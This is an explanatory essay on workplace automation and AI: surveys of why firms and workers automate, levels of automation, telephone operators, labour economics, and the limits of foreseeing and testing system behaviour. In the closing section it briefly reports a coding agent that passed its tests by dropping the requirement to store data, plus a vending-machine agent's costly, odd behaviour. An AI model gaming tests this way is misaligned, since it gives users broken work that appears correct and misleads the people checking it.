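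Workers may also want to be rid of a task because it seems pointless. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) had 202 American workers rate 171 tasks on questions such as whether anything important would change if they stopped doing them. For each standard deviation increase in a task's pointlessness score, the wish to have AI do it was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. An employer could drop a task that really is pointless instead of automating it, but Ghia and colleagues caution that a task may feel pointless and still serve a purpose such as compliance or accountability.

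The tasks AI could do are not necessarily the ones workers want automated. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that workers associated the tasks most exposed to AI with more creativity, happiness and freedom than other tasks. The researchers estimated exposure from patents, so the finding concerns tasks AI could plausibly do or speed up, not tasks employers have automated.

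In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues extended the question beyond paid work. Between April and July 2026, they surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. They wrote scenarios, such as booking travel or coping with emotional distress, for nine areas of life. There were 45 in total, and each person saw one from each area. For each scenario, they asked how much of the task the person would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. People chose "the entire amount" in 15.0% of cases and "none" in 16.0%. They were most willing to hand over travel and communication, and least willing to hand over mental health and emotional support.

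Trust was the strongest predictor of wanting automation. On a scale from 0 to 4, people wanted 0.47 points more automation for each additional point of trust in the AI, with other factors held constant. Each additional point of wanting the AI to take the lead added 0.20, though this is close to wanting automation itself. People who had already used AI for the task wanted 0.16 points more. Expected savings added only 0.07 per point, and worry that life would become less fulfilling subtracted 0.08. Worry about privacy had no detectable effect once the other factors were accounted for.

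These are associations, and some could run in either direction. For example, people may trust an AI because they have already handed tasks to it. The participants were also fairly keen on AI, with 62% reporting a positive attitude and more than half using language models at least daily.

Money seems to matter little in these results as a reason for wanting a task automated, but few people would pay much for the service. The median offer for a one-off service was $10, and 28.8% of the offers were zero.

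### How much control people want to keep

Most people in these surveys wanted some part in the task even when they welcomed automation. Shao and colleagues asked workers how much human involvement they wanted, on a scale from 1, where the AI works alone, to 5, where it cannot function without continuous human involvement. The middle level, an equal partnership, was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. On 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary.

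The researchers describe these answers as how much involvement workers want, but they asked how much collaboration "would be needed" to do the task effectively. A worker who thinks AI is unreliable might answer "a lot" while wishing the task needed no attention. Some of the apparent desire for partnership may therefore reflect workers' judgement of AI in early 2025, which could change as the systems improve.

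Wheeler and colleagues let people who wanted the AI to do at least a little of a task explain in their own words how it should go about it. In 66.2% of the 2,156 usable answers, people asked for help or collaboration. In 48.0% they asked the AI to carry out the task itself, and in 25.6% they asked for both. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

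The researchers conclude that people often want to delegate much of the work while keeping some involvement, oversight or the final say. The final say has the least support, since only 8.8% of the answers explicitly reserved a right to review, approve, choose or overrule. That is probably an underestimate, because the question was about how the AI should do the task, and some people would have taken their own authority for granted. The trust ratings also suggest that people want a human involved. On a five-point scale, participants rated their trust in a human worker at 3.41, in a team of human and AI at 3.43, and in an AI alone at 3.02.

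Builders of agents keep people involved too, mostly because they have no better way to tell whether the result is right. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of agents took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. People checked the output of 74% of the systems, although only 31 builders answered that question and the figure includes checks during development. A coding agent can run a program's tests and find some of its own mistakes within minutes, but a mistake by an agent that handles insurance approvals may go unnoticed until a company loses money or a patient's treatment is delayed. The researchers collected these figures in 2025 and expect the details to change.

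Some tasks may get less checking than they need. Workers in the study by Ghia and colleagues thought that the tasks they found pointless also required less of their involvement. Processing loan applications and preparing legal documents both scored high for pointlessness, but a mistake in either can do a customer real harm. Workers' boredom with a task is a good reason to consider automating it, but it doesn't make checking less necessary.

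### What the questionnaires left out

The table below groups the answers roughly by the four reasons for automating given in the previous section. The percentages come from different questions and groups of people, so they are not comparable across columns.

| Reason | Firms using AI | Workers | Users | Builders of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger or impossibility | No such option | No such option | No such option | Reducing risk (12%) |
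| Difficulty | Quality or reliability (49.4%) | Repetitive (46.6%), better quality (46.6%), stressful (25.5%) | Repetitive, stressful or complicated tasks | – |
| Extending what people can do | Wider range of goods or services (23.9%) | Handling more output | Staying organised when busy | Less need for expertise from several fields (18%) |
| Cheap, available technology | Automating labour (27.6%) | No such option | Expected savings, in a separate question | Fewer hours of human work (72%) |

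Several answers don't fit neatly into one row. A firm might automate labour because people are expensive, make mistakes or get hurt doing the work. Upgrading an outdated process could belong in any row. Freeing time for higher-value work counts as an extension only if the word is used as loosely as Amazon's Tye Brady used it.

Danger is the largest omission from these reasons. This is understandable for the workers, because the researchers asked only about computer tasks, which seldom injure anyone. It matters more in the business survey, because the Census Bureau gave the same six answers to firms that used robots. A foundry that bought a robot to keep its staff away from molten metal could tick "automate tasks performed by labor" or "some other reason", but neither answer would show that safety was the reason. The builders' answer about risk is a poor substitute, because it could cover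 financial losses as well as worker safety.

The Census Bureau included cost and safety elsewhere in the questionnaire, but only as obstacles to adoption. Firms could report that a technology was too expensive or that they had concerns about safety and security, and many named high cost. They could not report that they had adopted AI because it was cheap.

### Stated reasons and operative reasons

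Even with a better list, the reason a firm gives may not be the one that decided the matter. A company that buys a chatbot for customer service may expect faster answers, want to retire an old telephone system and plan to employ fewer staff, and it can sincerely tick all three boxes. Unranked answers cannot show which reason was decisive, because they don't reveal whether the company would still have bought the chatbot if, for instance, it saved no wages.

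Respondents may also give the reason that sounds better. The U.S. Census Bureau warns that firms may be reluctant to report job cuts even in a confidential survey, and the same reluctance could lead a manager to tick "quality" and leave "labor" blank. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have withheld honest answers because they feared for their jobs or suspected surveillance.

Survey results also depend on whom researchers ask. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, compares two surveys. In one, about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work. The other, of senior leaders, implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. The note attributes such gaps mainly to differences in samples and in what each survey counts, but adds that question wording and a wish to give acceptable answers may contribute. Both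 could also affect the reasons people give for using AI.

Firms' behaviour is a partial check on the reasons they give. Acemoglu and colleagues found that firms that paid higher wages were more likely to adopt AI, robots and the other technologies in the survey. The cost condition predicts this, but these firms may also have more skilled staff who can make new technology work, so the finding does not prove that wages were the motive.

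### Whether firms got what they wanted

In July 2026 Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, compared the motives from the 2019 survey with later changes in each industry's output, inputs and productivity. The clearest result was that productivity grew relatively faster in industries where expanding the range of goods or services had been a relatively strong motive, according to TechInformed. This was true of both output per unit of labour and total factor productivity, the part of output that labour, equipment and other inputs do not account for.

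The results for automating labour were less clear. Industries where this was a strong motive showed no statistically significant relative fall in labour's contribution to output growth. They did use more capital and buy fewer services from other firms. This may be because AI replaced outside contractors more than the firms' own staff, but industry totals cannot show whether that happened.

The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, a summary of the paper, stresses that the data are coarse and that the study often found no clear link between a motive and its outcome. Any link would be hard to see because there were few adopters. Firms that used AI employed 12.6% of American workers in 2016–18, and firms employing 55% of those workers cited automating labour as a motive. These firms had about 7% of the workforce, so even a sizeable change in them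 could be too small to notice in industry-wide figures. The lack of a clear link is therefore weak evidence that firms failed to save labour. The result on new products is stronger, but industries that were already growing quickly may have had more reason to expand their range.

A more recent survey of executives had broadly similar results. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) report that productivity gains from AI seem to come mainly from innovation and demand, and less from cutting costs. But the measured gains were smaller than those executives perceived. According to the survey's *AI Survey Appendix*, many of the results are unweighted, so they describe the average firm in the sample rather than the economy as a whole.

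## Whether automation replaces people or changes their part

Human factors researchers often object to the idea that a machine can take over one task and leave the rest of a person's work as it was. David Woods, Sidney Dekker and others call this idea the "substitution myth". They argue that a machine creates new work, because someone has to set it up, coordinate with it and understand what it is doing.

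Parasuraman and Riley describe how part of this new work is deciding when to use automation that can be switched on and off, a decision operators never faced while the task was manual. Operators may rely on the automation too much or neglect it when it would have helped, which Parasuraman and Riley call misuse and disuse respectively. Frequent false alarms are a common cause of disuse.

Sheridan likewise thought it silly to set astronauts against robots in space exploration, since some combination would do better than either alone. But the essay in which Sheridan wrote that automation would never replace people also lists "threatened or actual unemployment" among the ways it alienates them. The two statements are compatible if the first is about systems and the second about individuals, since a power station may always need operators and still employ half as many as before.

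### Telephone operators

Automation ended the jobs of most American telephone operators. In the early twentieth century, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. With dial telephones, callers did a little of the operator's work by dialing the number, and machinery at the exchange made the connection.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied this change between 1920 and 1940 at AT&T, then the country's largest employer. In the 2020 working-paper version, they estimate that telephone operators made up roughly 2% of the female workforce in 1920 and around half of AT&T's staff.

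Cities switched to dial telephones in different years, so the researchers could compare those that had switched with similar ones that had not. They focused on 2,846 cities with at most 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940. Cities of this size usually converted all their telephones at once, and the switch took only a few minutes. When a city switched, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%.

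To find out what happened to the operators, Feigenbaum and Gross traced women from one census to the next using family trees on a genealogy website, since many had changed their surname when they married. Ten years later, operators from cities that had switched were less likely to be working than comparable women, and those who had jobs were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations.

The next generation of young women fared better. Their employment rate did not fall, because more of them became typists, secretaries or food service workers. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed such workers before. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this growth as new work that firms developed once these women were available. The losses seem to have outweighed the gains in cities that depended on manufacturing and in those where the Great Depression had weakened demand.

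The human factors account fits the operators who stayed. They handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, which were harder and needed more experience. The exchanges also needed technicians to maintain the new equipment, but these were mostly men, so little of the new work went to the women who had lost their jobs.

Mechanical switching spread slowly across the country. Inventors had working switches by the early 1890s, but only 32% of the telephones in AT&T's network had dials by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The last exchanges converted in 1978. *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2022) attributes the slow pace to the switchboard's connections with nearly every other part of the business.

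It is uncertain whether the labour market would recover as well from AI. Telephone operators were a small part of the workforce, while AI affects many occupations at once, including the clerical ones that the next generation of women entered. Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge the difference in scale but point out that operators' jobs disappeared more abruptly than most jobs at risk today.

### Levels and stages of automation

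Between a manual switchboard and a dial telephone there is room for many intermediate arrangements. In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels to describe them. In the simplified version that Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reproduces, the computer does the following:

1. It gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. It lists all the possible actions.
3. It narrows the list to a few.
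4. It suggests one action.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then carries it out.
7. It acts by itself and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

A small step on the scale can greatly change the person's job. At level 5 the machine does nothing while the operator is out of the room, but at level 6 it acts anyway. From level 7 upwards the person can only find out what has already happened and try to correct it.

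A single level of automation is often too crude to describe a whole system, so in 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a task into four stages, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. In a chemical plant, a sensor acquires the temperature and a predictive display analyses where it is heading. A program might then suggest more cooling but leave the operator to open the valve. That plant has a high level of automation in the first two stages and a low level in the last.

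Inagaki applies the stages to the system that warns pilots of a mid-air collision. The system detects the other aircraft and assesses the danger by itself, then tells the pilots to climb or descend. He grades it at level 4 for both deciding and acting, because pilots may disregard the advice if they are sure it is wrong and the system cannot move the controls.

Automation of the early stages can also affect decisions that formally remain with people. If an engine catches fire during take-off, some aircraft delay the fire bell until they have climbed to a safe height, such as 400 feet, so that it does not distract the pilots. This is probably sensible, but the designers have decided in advance what the pilots will know when they make their next choice.

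Leaving the last stage to people is not always safer either. In 1995 a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. After a ground proximity warning, its pilots applied full thrust but forgot to retract the speed brakes, panels on the wings that they had extended earlier to slow the aircraft. Inagaki thinks that retracting them automatically could have prevented the crash. The automation would have taken over one of the pilots' actions to help them do what they were trying to do.

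Some researchers, including Jamieson, Skraaning and David Kaber, doubt how useful these scales are in practice because the scales may not describe how operators of complex systems behave. The level of automation is also different from how much control the operator has. An operator who sets a target temperature and can change it at any time may have more control over the vessel than one struggling with a stiff valve, even though the machine does more of the work.

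### Grading a coding agent

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, is a useful test of the scale. A developer who asks it to find and fix a bug in a program can make it ask permission before each edit or command, or let it work unattended. The table gives approximate levels for both.

| Stage | What the agent does | With approval | Unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Searches the files and reads error messages | 7 | 8 |
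| Analysing | Works out the likely cause | 4 | 8 |
| Deciding | Chooses a repair | 4 | 8 |
| Acting | Edits files and runs the program | 5 | 8 or 9 |

When approval is switched on, the agent still chooses which files to read, but it presents one diagnosis and one repair that the developer can reject. The unattended agent keeps a record of its commands, which puts it at level 8 for a developer who looks at the record. Many developers will read only the closing summary, and because the agent chooses what goes into it, the arrangement is then closer to level 9.

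The scale works less well for an agent than for a collision warning, because an agent makes many decisions in a single assignment. A developer who approves a plan is at level 5 for the plan, but the agent may then make hundreds of smaller choices the plan did not cover.

Anthropic measures something similar in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models. For the June 2026 report, Anthropic had a classifier rate how much Claude decided for itself, from 1 for none to 5 for extreme. Claude Code scored an average of 0.37 points higher than ordinary chat and Cowork, a product that people use for longer assignments. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more to Claude Code on the same tasks. For blog posts and articles, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, whereas the median Claude Code session took one prompt.

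A gap of 0.26 points remained when both groups used Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models. A product's design therefore seems to affect how much people hand over, even when the AI's underlying ability is the same.

### Three ways of dividing the work

Inagaki, following the engineer William Rouse, describes three rules for deciding which tasks to automate: give each task to the person or the machine, whichever does it better; automate everything possible; or choose whatever costs least.

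Fitts's list is the best-known guide to what people and machines each do better. Besides the human strengths mentioned earlier, such as improvising, it includes long-term memory for large amounts of information, inductive reasoning and judgement. The machine strengths it lists are speed, force, repetition, calculation, deductive reasoning, doing many things at once, and storing information briefly before erasing it completely.

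Critics found the list too general even when its contents were current. A person may do a task better than a machine in the morning but worse after ten hours, or when there is little time. Sheridan pointed out that a designer would need data on each setting, and that such data hardly exist. He wanted to keep the facts about what each does best but stop treating people and machines as competitors, because he saw them as complementary.

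Leftover allocation, the second rule, avoids the comparison. Inagaki adds to Bainbridge's objections that operators may not be sure which tasks are theirs, because the division depends on what engineers could build and has no logic that an operator could work out.

Economic allocation applies the cost condition described earlier, so its results can differ for identical work. A company might automate billing enquiries in a high-wage country and employ people to answer the same enquiries in a low-wage one.

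All three rules assign a task permanently, which is often unnecessary. Pilots usually steer and control height themselves during take-off, hand one or both tasks to the automation later in the flight, and may take either back for landing. Engineers call this trading control. They call it sharing control when the person and machine work on the same function at the same time, as when a lane-keeping system gently turns the wheel while the driver steers. Counting the automated functions would not reveal either arrangement.

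### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo treat production as a range of tasks, some done by people and others by machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, and workers lose the income from them. Economists call this the displacement effect. Automation also lowers costs, so firms can produce more and may need more people for the remaining tasks. This is the productivity effect. Firms may also create new tasks in which people have an advantage.

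In simplified form, total wages are *W* = *s* × *Y*, where *Y* is the value of output and *s* is the share of that value that goes to workers. Displacement lowers *s*, higher productivity raises *Y*, and new tasks raise *s* again.

Suppose output is 100 and workers receive 60% of it, so total wages are 60. If automation reduces their share to 50%, output has to rise to 120 to keep total wages at 60. If output rises only to 110, total wages fall to 55. New tasks that raise the workers' share to 55% would then bring total wages to 60.5.

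Total employment can recover even if the workers who were displaced do not, as happened with telephone operators. A larger gain in output also doesn't always help workers more. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* presents a model of the American economy in 2030 in which each job is a bundle of tasks that AI leaves alone, assists, automates or creates. In scenarios where AI raises growth to at most about twice its normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range and wages hold steady or rise. In scenarios where growth is faster than any in history, society is far richer, but knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer.

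This qualifies the earlier point that workers may have more to fear from mediocre machines. A much better machine creates more wealth, but if it can do nearly every task, the extra spending may create little work for people.

Automating some tasks can make the tasks that still need people more valuable. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, a summary of a working paper by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), explains that work a technology can take over tends to lose value, while work that it cannot do but that still has to be done tends to gain value. If an AI system drafts a contract in a minute, the timing of the deal depends on when a lawyer can approve it, so an extra hour of that lawyer's time is worth more to the firm.

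Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 their company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee, and human attention had become the limit on what the agents could produce. The company's hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical expertise and implementation.

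Higher value does not guarantee higher pay. If many lawyers lose their drafting work and compete to approve contracts, the price of approval may fall. The bottleneck may also be temporary, because a firm has more reason to automate a task that delays the rest of its work.

### A job with ten tasks

Suppose a firm translates product manuals. Each manual takes 40 hours of work, divided into ten four-hour tasks, and ten translators complete ten manuals a week. The firm then automates six of the tasks, including the first draft and the page layout. People still do the other four, such as agreeing technical terms with the client and rewriting safety warnings. These take 16 hours, and checking the machine's work takes another four, so each manual now needs 20 hours of human work.

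| Demand | Manuals a week | Hours of human work | Translators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 10 | 400 | 10 |
| Unchanged | 10 | 200 | 5 |
| Up by half | 15 | 300 | 7.5 |
| Doubled | 20 | 400 | 10 |
| Tripled | 30 | 600 | 15 |

If demand stays fixed, half the translators lose their jobs. For all ten to keep their jobs, demand has to double, which is the ratio of the old hours per manual (40) to the new (20). This ratio rises as the machine takes over more tasks. If it took over eight tasks and checking still needed four hours, each manual would need only 12 hours, and demand would have to more than triple.

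Whether demand grows depends largely on the clients. If wages were the firm's only cost and it passed on the whole saving, the price of a manual would halve. The ten jobs would then survive if clients kept spending the same total. A manufacturer might do that by having its manuals translated into more languages, but a company that needs one manual in one language would spend less.

The job changes for the remaining translators regardless of demand. The four tasks that used to take up 40% of their week now take up 80%, and checking takes up the rest. They may like this more or less than the old job, depending on which tasks are left.

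In its January report, *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) considered what would remain of various occupations without all the tasks it had seen Claude perform. Travel agents would lose complicated planning but still buy tickets and collect payments. Property managers would lose bookkeeping but still negotiate contracts. The same kind of automation could therefore make one job less skilled and another more skilled. However, this is a thought experiment, and employers could combine the remaining tasks differently.

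### What American firms report

The best recent survey of firms is an AI supplement that the US Census Bureau added to its Business Trends and Outlook Survey from November 2025 to February 2026. About 117,000 businesses responded, only around 10% of those it approached. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66% of firms used AI only to augment tasks, while 91% used it to augment at least some. Among firms that had used AI to replace tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number.

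According to TechInformed, the 66% is a share of only those firms that reported any effect of AI on workers' tasks in the previous six months. At most 34% of these firms can have replaced tasks. If 29% of those replaced more than a small number, they make up at most about 10% of the firms that reported any effect.

This supports the human factors position, at least for the typical firm in early 2026. Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment. But these percentages again give small and large firms equal weight, and large firms more often adopt AI to automate labour. A firm is also unlikely to report jobs lost elsewhere, such as at an outside translation agency it stops paying.

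*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* links employment cuts to firms using AI in more business functions and investing more in it. Workers' own use of AI for tasks such as writing had no significant link with cuts once the researchers accounted for these factors. Perhaps firms save labour mainly when they reorganise around the technology, although firms that were already planning cuts may have invested more in AI.

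### What people do in conversations with Claude

Anthropic classes a conversation with Claude as automation if the person hands over a task with little input, and as augmentation if they learn from Claude, have it check their work or develop something with it step by step. On Claude's consumer site, 56% of conversations were augmentation and 41% automation in January 2025. By August automation had overtaken augmentation, but in November augmentation led again, by 52% to 45%.

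Anthropic's (2026) March report, *Learning curves*, found that augmentation had risen slightly further by February 2026. Automation is much more common when Claude runs inside other companies' software through a programming interface, though its share there had dropped sharply.

These changes are hard to interpret because the mix of products and users keeps shifting. Coding had been moving from the consumer site to the programming interface, and many casual users had recently joined the site. Anthropic suggests that new features may have encouraged the more collaborative use it saw in November.

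The classification also does not show whether AI replaced anyone. A person who asks Claude to translate a letter has automated the task, but may never have considered paying a translator. An editor who improves texts with Claude is using it for augmentation, but may get through enough work that the publisher does not hire a second editor.

People can still take part in conversations that Anthropic counts as "automation". The category includes conversations in which someone asks Claude for an email and then tells it to make the email more casual. On the ten-level scale, that is closer to rejecting one suggestion and asking for another than to letting a machine act alone.

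### Call centres and hiring

Job losses are clearer in call centres. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts global call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in only the last eight of the 70 quarterly readings since 2009, and the latest of these falls was the steepest.

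The decline began in high-income countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, but the timing alone does not prove that chatbots caused it. Comparing call centres with other office work strengthens the case. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to follow other office and administrative jobs. After ChatGPT launched, it stalled or fell while other white-collar work kept growing. A general slump would have affected both, though a change specific to customer service, such as better self-service websites, could also explain the difference.

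Few of the workers who leave seem to move into better-paid jobs. Revelio Labs found that in these countries only 10.8% of those who moved went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay rose by 7% to 13%. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. As with the telephone operators, growth elsewhere in the economy did little to help many of the people who had to move.

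Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* reports that employment in the Philippine call-centre industry nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million. This seems to be a counterexample, but economists who spoke to Fortune (2026) suggested that AI may help companies move such work abroad. Emma Harrington of the University of Virginia argued that labour is easier to trade between countries when language is less of a barrier.

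Both sets of figures can be right. The Philippine increase covers nine years, most of them before the global decline began, and jobs can move to the Philippines while the world total shrinks. If a chatbot answers half of an American company's calls and better language tools let the company move the other half to Manila, the Philippines gains jobs while the United States loses them. A machine would then have taken over only some of the lost American work.

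A fall of 5.3% over nearly three years is also far smaller than the 50% to 80% fall that followed the dial telephone. The dial took over nearly all local calls in a city within minutes, while a chatbot passes the calls it cannot handle to people. The comparison slightly understates the chatbot's effect, because AT&T took six decades to convert its whole network.

Elsewhere, automation may mainly affect hiring. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) likewise suggests that AI may be slowing recruitment in the United States more than it is raising unemployment. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior posts had become a smaller share of Anthropic's own technical hiring.

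Up to 40% of telephone operators left each year, so AT&T could have cut many of their jobs without layoffs by not replacing those who left. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that automation may have closed off a first job for as many as 10% to 15% of the young women in the most affected generations. Surveys that ask firms about layoffs, or ask employees whether AI has changed their work, would miss most of such a loss because the people affected were never hired.

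### Counting tasks, jobs and conversations

The same change at the translation firm can produce very different statistics. The firm has automated 60% of its tasks, but it has lost 50% of its jobs if demand stayed fixed and none if demand doubled. If a translator has the AI draft each manual in one conversation and then discusses the wording with it in three more, a classifier would label only 25% of those conversations as automation.

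Even a count of tasks depends on where one task ends and the next begins. Anthropic found that Claude Code splits coding work into many smaller requests, which Anthropic's classifier labels as separate tasks, though a developer may think of the whole assignment as one. Tasks also differ in length, so automating six short tasks could save less time than automating one long one.

The same problem affects the figures on how widely people use AI. In the Census supplement, 18% of firms used it in a business function, but these firms employed 32% of workers. Equitable Growth reports that 45% of workers use generative AI for their jobs. Anthropic has seen Claude perform at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49% of occupations, but this does not mean that Claude does a quarter of the work. EIG (2026), an American think tank, warns that some workers use AI inside other software without knowing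 it, and that workers who use AI may rely on it for very different shares of their tasks.

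## Why designers cannot foresee everything a system will do

Before a machine takes over a task, its designers have to decide how it will behave in situations that have not happened yet. Some later failures come from mistakes that more care would often have prevented, such as a cooling valve too small for a hot summer. Others would surprise even careful designers. The system may meet conditions nobody anticipated, its parts may affect each other in unexpected ways, its instructions may not express what people wanted, or it may have learned behaviour that nobody programmed.

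### Conditions nobody listed

In 2025 Anthropic had Claude run a small vending machine in its office, choosing the stock and setting prices to make a profit. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the business lost money in the first month. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. Anthropic then used improved models and added a second AI agent as "CEO", and the business did much better in the company's offices. But when the Wall Street Journal tried the same system in its own offices, the business ended up more than $1,000 in the red, after ordering live fish and letting someone have a PlayStation 5 for free.

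Anthropic already knew that customers would push for bargains, because its own staff had done so. But designers can know about a kind of condition without foreseeing every form it will take with different people in a different building.

### Parts that interact

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents even if people build and run them well, because small failures combine in ways that nobody planned for. He thought this was likely in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complex here means that parts affect each other through hidden or unintended paths, and tightly coupled means that each event quickly sets off the next, leaving little time to think. He called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent.

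Perrow's best-known example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The main pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left valves closed after maintenance, so the water could not get through. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had been signaled to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, and part of the core melted. The plant could have coped with any one of these failures on its own.

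Perrow's theory is difficult to test because he had no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling. Critics point to aircraft carriers, which seem to be very complex and tightly coupled but have few major accidents. The more modest claim that designers check parts more thoroughly than combinations of parts does not depend on the whole theory.

A recent software bug shows the same thing on a small scale. In April 2026 a programmer tested lean-zip, a file-compression program, and reported the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. A compressed archive records the size of its contents. Lean-zip requested that much memory, without checking the figure, from the runtime, the supporting software that comes with the programming language. The runtime added 24 bytes for its own records. If the archive gave the largest number a 64-bit computer can hold, adding 24 made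 the total wrap around to 23, much as an old car's mileage counter returns to zero. The program could then read a large amount of data into a space of 23 bytes and overwrite whatever lay beyond it. A check in either lean-zip or the runtime would have prevented this.

### Instructions that miss the point

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It might bankrupt its owner with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener compared this to a horror story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. In both cases, the instruction leaves out most of what the person cares about. Wiener warned that if people cannot step in once a machine has started, they had better be sure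 that its purpose is what they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

*Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data. The database still passed its tests, which evidently did not check whether the data was still there afterwards, perhaps because nobody had imagined a database that didn't keep any. A developer could catch this shortcut by adding a test that saves a record, restarts the database and looks for the record, but that test would probably not catch a different shortcut.

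### Behaviour nobody wrote

An engineer can trace each action of a conventional program to an instruction that somebody wrote. When a system learns, engineers write the learning procedure, but much of the system's behaviour comes from training.

Wiener's example was a program that played checkers. It scored possible moves by factors such as the number of pieces and how freely they could move. From time to time it stopped playing and calculated which weighting of these factors best matched the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. The programmer had chosen the factors but not the final weights, and did not foresee some of the program's tactics. Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but he worried that they would understand it too late, long after it had finished its task.

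A modern language model has billions of learned values, compared with the checkers program's few weights, so inspecting them gives much less warning of what the model will do. During the vending experiment, Claude offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When people told it that it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team. It is very unlikely that anyone had instructed it to do either. The offer may have come from the human writing Claude learned from, in which shopkeepers have bodies and clothes.

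### What testing can show

Designers cannot test a complex system in every possible situation beforehand, because the number of situations grows very quickly with the number of conditions. Suppose 60 conditions matter, each either present or absent, such as a pump running or an alarm sounding. They make 2^60 combinations, or about 10^18. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take more than 36,000 years, and one more condition would double that.

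Testers can do far better by assuming that most faults depend on only a few conditions at once. Ten well-chosen tests can cover every combination of any two of the 60 conditions. But they may miss a fault that requires five particular conditions, and no choice of tests covers a condition that nobody listed.

Another approach is to run the system many times in realistic use and count the failures. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the probability of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians often set this probability to 5% and solve for *p* to find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures. The result, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is close to 3/*n*.

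After 10,000 clean runs, the bound is therefore 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures in a million runs. The true rate may be much lower, but the tests alone cannot establish that. They are also weak evidence of the failure rate under different conditions. Nobody could have used a perfect record in Anthropic's office to predict how the vending system would do at a newspaper.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013, American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive about 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles, or 275 million, without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. The table gives this test and two more demanding ones, for deaths and for less serious events.

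| What the driving would show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', given no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20%, if it is about the same as human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate better than human drivers', if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

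The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. At the same pace, 3,000 cars would cover the 275 million miles in five months but would still need about 17 years for the 11 billion.

A company can show fairly soon that its self-driving cars crash less often than human drivers do. But fatal crashes may have different causes from minor ones, so a lower crash rate does not show that the cars kill fewer people. Companies also keep changing the software, and miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

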